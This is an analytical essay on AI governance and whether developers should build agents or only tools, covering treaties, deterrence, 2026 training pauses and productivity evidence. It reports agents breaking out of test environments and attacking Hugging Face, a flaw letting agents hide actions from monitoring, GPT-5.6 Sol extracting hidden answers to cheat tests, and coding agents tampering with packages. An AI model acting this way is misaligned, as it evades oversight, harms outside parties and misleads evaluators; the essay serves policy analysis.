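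A treaty would also need a way to deal with violations. Article II of the draft treaty published alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids arguments about motive by treating any unauthorised development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. In MIRI's draft, a state accused of cheating has five days to respond. Penalties range from extra monitoring to sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyberattacks or military strikes. A state leaving the treaty must give 12 months' notice and help show that it can't go on to build superintelligence.

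The governing council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously, so it could hardly punish either of them for cheating. Each country would have to rely on its own spies and its own ability to stop the other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think countries' ability to stop one another could restrain them even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), their paper, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

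Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence, and fears that the project will either escape control or give the United States overwhelming power. China could secretly sabotage the training, then openly attack the data centre's computers, and finally threaten to bomb the building. The United States could do the same to China. If both know this, neither has much reason to start a project that would cost a fortune and never finish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as strategists once did with nuclear weapons, and aren't calling for attacks.

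MAIM requires less trust than a treaty, but it works only while projects are easy to damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, but points out that developers may become very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs. If they did, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A government might wrongly believe that its rival would not risk a war over a data centre. The same security that keeps criminals from stealing powerful models would also weaken deterrence.

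Deterrence doesn't favour tools over agents either, because a large data centre training an oracle looks much like one training an agent from outside. A country building only a tool could still be attacked unless it let its rival inspect the project, which would already be a large step toward a treaty. Deterrence also wouldn't stop smaller agents, such as programs that book flights or run phishing scams, because no government would risk a war over them.

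### Governments in 2026

Keep the Future Human, the website for Aguirre's essay, calls his four measures politically feasible. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't yet exist. As of early October 2026, no public reports show that a government has adopted either plan.

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This resembles an early step in MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, in which officials open secure lines of communication. In later steps, the two countries would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them. The dialogue has produced no such limits so far.

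Four days after the announcement, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. Trump said he would never "stifle" AI.

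The European Union goes further, because its AI Act is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which Aguirre would require reports. The maker of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Aguirre objects that the Act exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American firms and doesn't treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

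None of these arrangements limits agency itself. The AI Act comes closest, since the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and its access to other software when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. A highly autonomous model may therefore get closer supervision, but its developer can still sell it.

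## The view that careful developers should build agents themselves

If governments don't ban agents, a cautious company can argue that it should build them too. The argument is that agents will arrive anyway, so it is better for them to come from people who take the dangers seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says similar reasoning led to the company's founding.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that building powerful AI too fast is reckless, but that a company that refuses to build it gives up the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that the size of the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrict their systems. He is writing about powerful AI in general, but the argument applies directly to a developer deciding whether to build only non-agentic tools.

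### What a tool-only developer would give up

The most obvious loss from not building agents is money. Anthropic, which sells agents, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is hundreds of times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. LawZero has no product to sell yet, so the comparison doesn't show what a successful seller of non-agentic tools could raise. But a company that gives up agents must find another way to pay for computing and staff on its rivals' scale.

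A developer that builds only tools may also lose recruits. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the Race to the Top, and says customers and journalists sometimes produce it too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may name the practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. A tool-only developer could use the same method only if it were drawing recruits away from its rivals.

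The best evidence that a leading developer can influence the rules is Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI said the same day that it would match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei says the White House accord signed later that month recommended similar steps. Setting this example would probably have been harder for a small company selling only tools.

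Finally, a developer that doesn't build agents can't study the faults its own agents would have. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models could not yet act coherently as agents. He compares studying the dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he considers today's models far more informative.

A company without capable agents could not have run the test that OpenAI ran in September, when it set teams of agents to break out of its own research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression program that popular web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*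 (2026).

However, people can study agents they didn't build. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. Evaluators with enough access could learn much of what a builder learns. Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property, so for now building an agent still gives a developer an advantage in studying it.

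Building agents also speeds up the competition. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards that he considers far too low. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A careful developer that builds the best agents may therefore leave everyone less time to make them safe.

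### The race between countries

Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind the United States in mass-producing the most advanced chips, and that nobody should help it catch up. If he is right, a democracy that limited itself to tools would give up its lead.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize a stronger version of this claim, that a country should speed up its AI development to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. They define AGI as agents that match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Amodei says his strategy doesn't mean rushing to finish before less careful developers, so their criticism applies only partly to him.

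The case for racing rests on four assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, for the sake of argument, that AGI is feasible soon and that a country's security depends on who controls it. They dispute the other two.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else. They doubt that a small lead would be enough. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead instead of one, and its rivals could steal the leading model, train their own models on its answers or attack the data centre. A supporter of racing can reply that AI which speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control. This is a good answer for a government seeking world domination, but a company can gain a great deal from a lead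 of a few months without dominating anyone.

The other disputed assumption is that rivals are already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no AGI race between countries. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. A country that started racing could therefore create the race it feared. Since then, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". The assumption is more convincing for companies, because Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

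Supporters of racing add that AI's benefits would come sooner and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Delay does harm people, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But researchers also learn less when development is faster, because doubling its speed halves the time they have with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Knowing that a system is dangerous is also of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Amodei now also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

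Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the dispute as payoffs to one of two countries:

| Version of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After also doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the third, racing gains nothing if the rival holds back, but it is better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). If the rival's choice were fixed, a country that didn't know what that choice was should still race.

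Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's choice isn't fixed, because racing makes the rival more likely to race. They intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real quantities shows how much the better choice depends on this influence. If the rival is 90% likely to race when the country does, racing is worth 1.2 on average (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1). Restraint is worth 2.1 if it lowers that chance to 30%, but only 0.6 if it lowers it to 80%. It is better than racing only if it brings the chance below 60%.

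They think treaties, inspections and penalties could supply much of this influence. A single company has to rely mostly on its example.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. It also required Anthropic to pause training if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this requirement.

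Anthropic's reason was the "better us than them" argument. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it could fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. Some demanding protections, including a high level of security against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

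In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

The change fits Branwen's prediction that competition weakens voluntary limits. It also shows a weakness in the argument that careful developers should build agents themselves. A company that believes the world is safer when it leads can call almost any burdensome safeguard unsafe, because the safeguard might let a less careful rival overtake it. The belief may be sincere and even correct, but outsiders can't easily tell it from an excuse. A better test is whether the company ever accepts a safeguard that puts it at a real disadvantage.

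### The pauses of 2026

Both leading companies did hold back later that year, after their agents had broken out of tests.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
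| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during its August pause. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its own August measures in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

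Employees had also put pressure on the companies by publishing an open letter in July called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used the phrase in his September essay and linked to the letter. He proposed starting with outside evaluators, then having companies in democratic countries agree to limit their speed, then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies that agree to slow down could break competition law, so he wants the US government to give them a waiver.

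Rivals supported Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down more readily than they slowed down themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, if the account in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is right.

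OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after strengthening its security and blocking internet access. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company says the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. It wants shared standards so that careful developers don't lose out.

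Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of voluntary restraint, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It used the time to protect the model from theft, move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over a rival. But Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued, so the real loss of time may be smaller.

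Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders also can't check the original date, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start and what would count as being ready. The post says Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors, and takes this as some evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement there carries legal risk. It also says Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The pause affected future models more than current sales.

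Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research that makes later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might pass between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would add only 84 days.

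Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which officials could extend, and let officials stop the training or use of models that don't meet safety standards. He says only a law can ensure that companies generally comply. These proposals bring him closer to those who want governments to restrict AI, although he still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country and company.

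So far, rivals have followed Anthropic on outside evaluation, which doesn't require them to build more slowly. There is much less evidence that its delays have led them to delay too. By the reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*, this weakens the case for holding back alone, though the evidence covers only a few months.

### Slower development of agents

These pauses changed how quickly or safely the companies built agents, but the companies did not replace agents with tools. When OpenAI's September pause ended, it resumed reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to produce lasting goals. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows a new model to work on safety and security research.

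Anthropic and OpenAI have each said what would make them hold back further, and neither condition depends on whether a system is a tool or an agent. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every leading developer should promise the same.

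OpenAI's preferred way of measuring progress could even restrict tools. It suggests basing safety thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text (lower is better). A threshold based only on perplexity would treat a pure text predictor the same as an agent that predicted equally well. But OpenAI would use other tests too, and developers would pass the first threshold mainly by showing that people can still monitor the model. That may be easier for a system that only answers questions than for one that acts over thousands of steps.

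## How large the advantage of agents has proved

OpenAI and Anthropic kept building agents through the pauses of 2026, so they presumably expect agents to be worth a great deal. A fair amount of evidence now shows that agents can do much longer tasks than before and increase the amount of work people produce, but the gains in finished products and profits have been smaller. Most studies compare people who use agents with people who use little or no AI, so they don't show how much a company would lose by using the same model only as an adviser, as a tool-only rule would require.

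### Time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures an agent by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

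*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% time horizons for a series of models. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. It was 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 it doubled twice in six months.

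That apparent acceleration could be noise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the GPT-5 figure is right, the low end implies a doubling every eight months and the high end one every six weeks.

METR distrusts values above 16 hours because its test has too few tasks of that length. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If an agent solves nearly every task, METR has too few failures to locate the agent's limit.

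Cheating makes the measurement less reliable. METR's (2026) summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treats such attempts, and METR trusts none of these values. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

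Even a precise time horizon would describe only a certain kind of work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that every task is scored automatically, that none require agents to coordinate with anyone, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative.

A company also can't tell from the time horizon whether to prefer an agent or a tool. Suppose a job takes an expert 16 hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of doing it alone. An expert who consults the same model might finish in six hours and almost never fail.

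### Agents inside AI companies

The companies that build agents also use them heavily, and OpenAI has published the most detail about the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

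How useful a 46% success rate is depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result and does the task personally if the agent has failed. Delegation saves time, on average, only if the check takes less than the success rate times three hours. With OpenAI's figures, this gives:

| Kind of work | Success without help | Longest check that still saves time on a three-hour task |
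|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% | 45 minutes |

The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that a failed attempt is worthless. A researcher gains more if half of a failed attempt can be reused, but may lose days if a subtle error goes unnoticed. An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using if a quick test exposes its failures.

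In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that agents complete tasks about 16 minutes long 80% of the time at OpenAI, and tasks about 9 minutes long at the same rate at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a generous allowance for impossible or badly worded requests. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would still leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too long.

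OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly. In October, the median researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These answers don't measure how much agents speed up research.

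METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is better evidence on that point. Using benchmark scores since October 2025, METR estimated that they are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's task doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

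Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing it would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

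Anthropic seems to have got most of its gain from AI while people directed the work. Its researchers told METR that progress comes mainly from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous contributions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's warning of "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

Anthropic's measure suggests a faster shift. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so the figure is compatible with what METR heard. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and leading a task is different from finishing it without help.

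Both companies' assistants write and run code by themselves, so neither company's experience is a success for tools in Karnofsky's sense. Their experience does suggest that a company can keep people in charge of a project and still gain a lot by giving agents the smaller tasks.

At OpenAI, people also still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Talking with Codex in this way is close to consulting a tool, even though Codex can also act.

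### More code than products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of an ordinary business. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that the team has accepted.

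He and colleagues collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Early adopters were already much more productive than everyone else, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the benefit.

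A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company nearly doubled its output in April 2026, ten months after the order. Under the strictest controls for changes that affected everyone, the gain was about 1.5 times. The added changes were larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Most of the benefit was in newer code, with hardly any in the oldest.

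Human review then became the slow step, as Branwen would have predicted. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and the human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's extra output therefore came partly from less careful human review.

So far this doesn't seem to have hurt quality, because developers reversed or repaired merged changes at about the same rates as before. But those rates include only mistakes that somebody has noticed, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues also treat the company as a favourable case, since it put no limit on developers' spending on AI. They report that controlled experiments elsewhere have found speed-ups of 21–56% on isolated tasks, while a study of experienced open-source developers found a 19% slowdown.

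Many open-source projects also have little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in the projects of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The median gap between these and changes that did show signs of AI was 8 percentage points, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. But people reviewed less than 30% of the changes from contributors the paper calls fleet operators, down from about 50% in early 2024. The loss of human oversight may therefore be concentrated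 among the heaviest users of AI.

Agents don't always reduce the amount of review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes written by four of the five agents studied drew more comments than changes written by people, although projects accepted the agents' changes faster on average.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law can explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding took 36% of the time behind each release, and design, testing and deciding what to build took the rest, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise the number of releases by 30%.

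Agents have had even less effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Agents could be useful and still produce this result. Companies may take years to reorganise their work around them, and the share of companies reporting an effect doesn't change when the effect grows at a company that already reported one. Competition can also pass the benefit on to customers. If every accountancy firm halves its costs and then halves its fees, no firm earns more, but one that kept its old methods would lose its clients. Flat profits are therefore compatible with strong pressure to use agents, but harder to reconcile with the idea that early adopters are already far ahead of everyone else.

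### An agent alone or a person with advice

A direct test of Branwen's claim would compare work done by a model acting alone with work done by people who ask the same model for advice. No large trial of this kind appears to have been published for long projects.

Medicine offers some indirect evidence. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors diagnose written cases and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. Access made little difference, with a median score of 76% for the doctors who had it and 74% for those who didn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

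This supports Branwen's suspicion that people can hold a good system back. But GPT-4 only answered questions about cases that somebody had already written up. It did better than the doctors without examining a patient or ordering a test, so the result isn't evidence that acting improved its thinking. A hospital could get the same gain from a tool by training its doctors to use the advice better.

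METR has compared agents with human labour by cost, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. An agent is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

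METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. It then gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. On this task, an employer should have bought a little work from the best agents and then paid people to continue. This is only one task, and newer models may do better.

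### Prediction without action

In some sciences, systems that only predict are already the best available. AlphaFold's developers have published more than 200 million predicted protein structures, and a biologist can look one up without giving the program any power to act.

Non-agentic AI has also improved weather forecasting. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compared Google DeepMind's GraphCast with the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) tested a model that forecasts probabilities, and it outperformed the Centre's equivalent on 97% of 1,320 measures. The Centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional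 one since 2025.

Protein structure and weather suit predictors for similar reasons. The question stays the same, there are decades of records to learn from, and answers can eventually be checked against measurements. The ability to act adds little, because a forecaster can't change the weather. People can also keep making the decisions, since a forecast that takes a minute to produce leaves officials days to decide whether to evacuate a town.

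AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring in laboratories, and weather models depend on data from satellites, balloons and aircraft. Branwen's argument about active learning implies that an agent might improve the predictions by choosing which protein to measure next, or where an aircraft should drop its sensors. But when an experiment takes weeks or a flight takes hours, a person can approve each choice with hardly any delay.

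These successes show that some very valuable uses of AI need no agency, and that a rival would gain little by building an agent for them. They don't show that a predictor could replace a coding agent, since a customer who wants working software can't do much with the probability that a program has a fault.

### Who paid for the incidents

Agents also cause harm that the productivity studies leave out. In the break-ins of 2026, the first people harmed were outsiders. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. So the victim had to detect and deal with the attack before the developer knew that its agents were probably involved. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that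 summer.

The developers also lost time to pauses and had to move staff to safety work. The time that OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and OpenAI reports that the growth picked up significantly after the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI. Some of the safety work, however, will make later agents more useful.

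Ordinary customers face a smaller version of the same problem. An agent that passes a test by finding the hidden answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, produces a result that looks finished. The customer then has to check how the agent got the result as well as whether it works, and the extra checking reduces the time the agent saves.

Despite all this, agents have been worthwhile for the companies that build them. OpenAI's researchers gave the 40% answer in a report published four months after the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had losses but no such benefit, so the balance looks very different to an outsider.

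### Where agency pays

The advantage of agents varies greatly from field to field:

| Field | Gain from letting the system act | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking computers and stopping attacks | Large, because minutes matter and a program can quickly test whether an attempt worked | Attackers, and defenders who automate their response |
| Monitoring and other routine computer work | Large, where checking is easy | Employers and the companies that sell agents |
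| Writing software | Moderate; smaller in old code and in finished products | Teams working on new code, while reviewers get more work |
| AI research | Probably large when people direct the agents; unproven when nobody does | The leading AI companies |
| Drug development | Small while clinical trials take years | Laboratories with many routine tasks |
| Weather and protein structure | Close to none | Anyone who uses the predictions |

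A weather service could adopt a tool-only rule and give up very little. An AI company would give up much more, because agents help most with writing code and running experiments, which is how it builds its next model. The loss may also grow quickly. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so a company that can compete without agents today might not be able to in another year.

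## How easily a tool becomes an agent

A company that sells only tools also has to consider what its customers will do with them. If a customer can turn a tool into an agent in an afternoon, a policy of selling only tools restrains the company but hardly anyone else.

### A predictor and a short program

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to leave by the end of the month. He has a predictor that gives honest probabilities and has no preference about who lives in the flat. It estimates that the tenant's chance of leaving is 0.2 if the landlord sends a letter, 0.5 if he offers £2,000 and 0.9 if he turns off the heating. The predictor is a tool as long as the landlord reads these numbers and decides what to do.

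He could instead write a program that can send emails, make payments and control the thermostat. It would repeat four steps:

1. List the available actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely the tenant is to leave, given each action and everything that has happened so far.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Record the result and go back to step 1, unless the tenant has left.

In symbols, the program picks the action *a* with the highest P(G | a, h), where G is the goal and h is the record of past events. It turns off the heating. If the tenant buys an electric heater, that goes into the record and the program looks for another way to reach G. The program and the predictor together form a persistent agent, although the predictor only answers questions. The goal is in step 2, where anyone can read or replace it.

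The program could also ask about harm:

| Action | Chance that the tenant leaves | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Send a letter | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Offer £2,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Turn off the heating | 0.9 | 0.15 |

If the program rules out any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, it offers the money. But that limit is a line of code, and whoever writes the program can leave it out. The landlord has a reason to leave it out, because it cuts his chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5. The predictor would give the same honest answers with or without the limit, which is why the safety theorem for Scientist AI doesn't cover agents that people build around it.

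A bar also has to cover actions nobody thought of. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that downloaded published solutions to their test problems. After the testers closed the network, some agents tampered with the software packages stored on the test machine or supplied a fake version of a package. A bar based on predicted harm would handle such actions better than a list of forbidden actions, provided the predictor recognised the harm.

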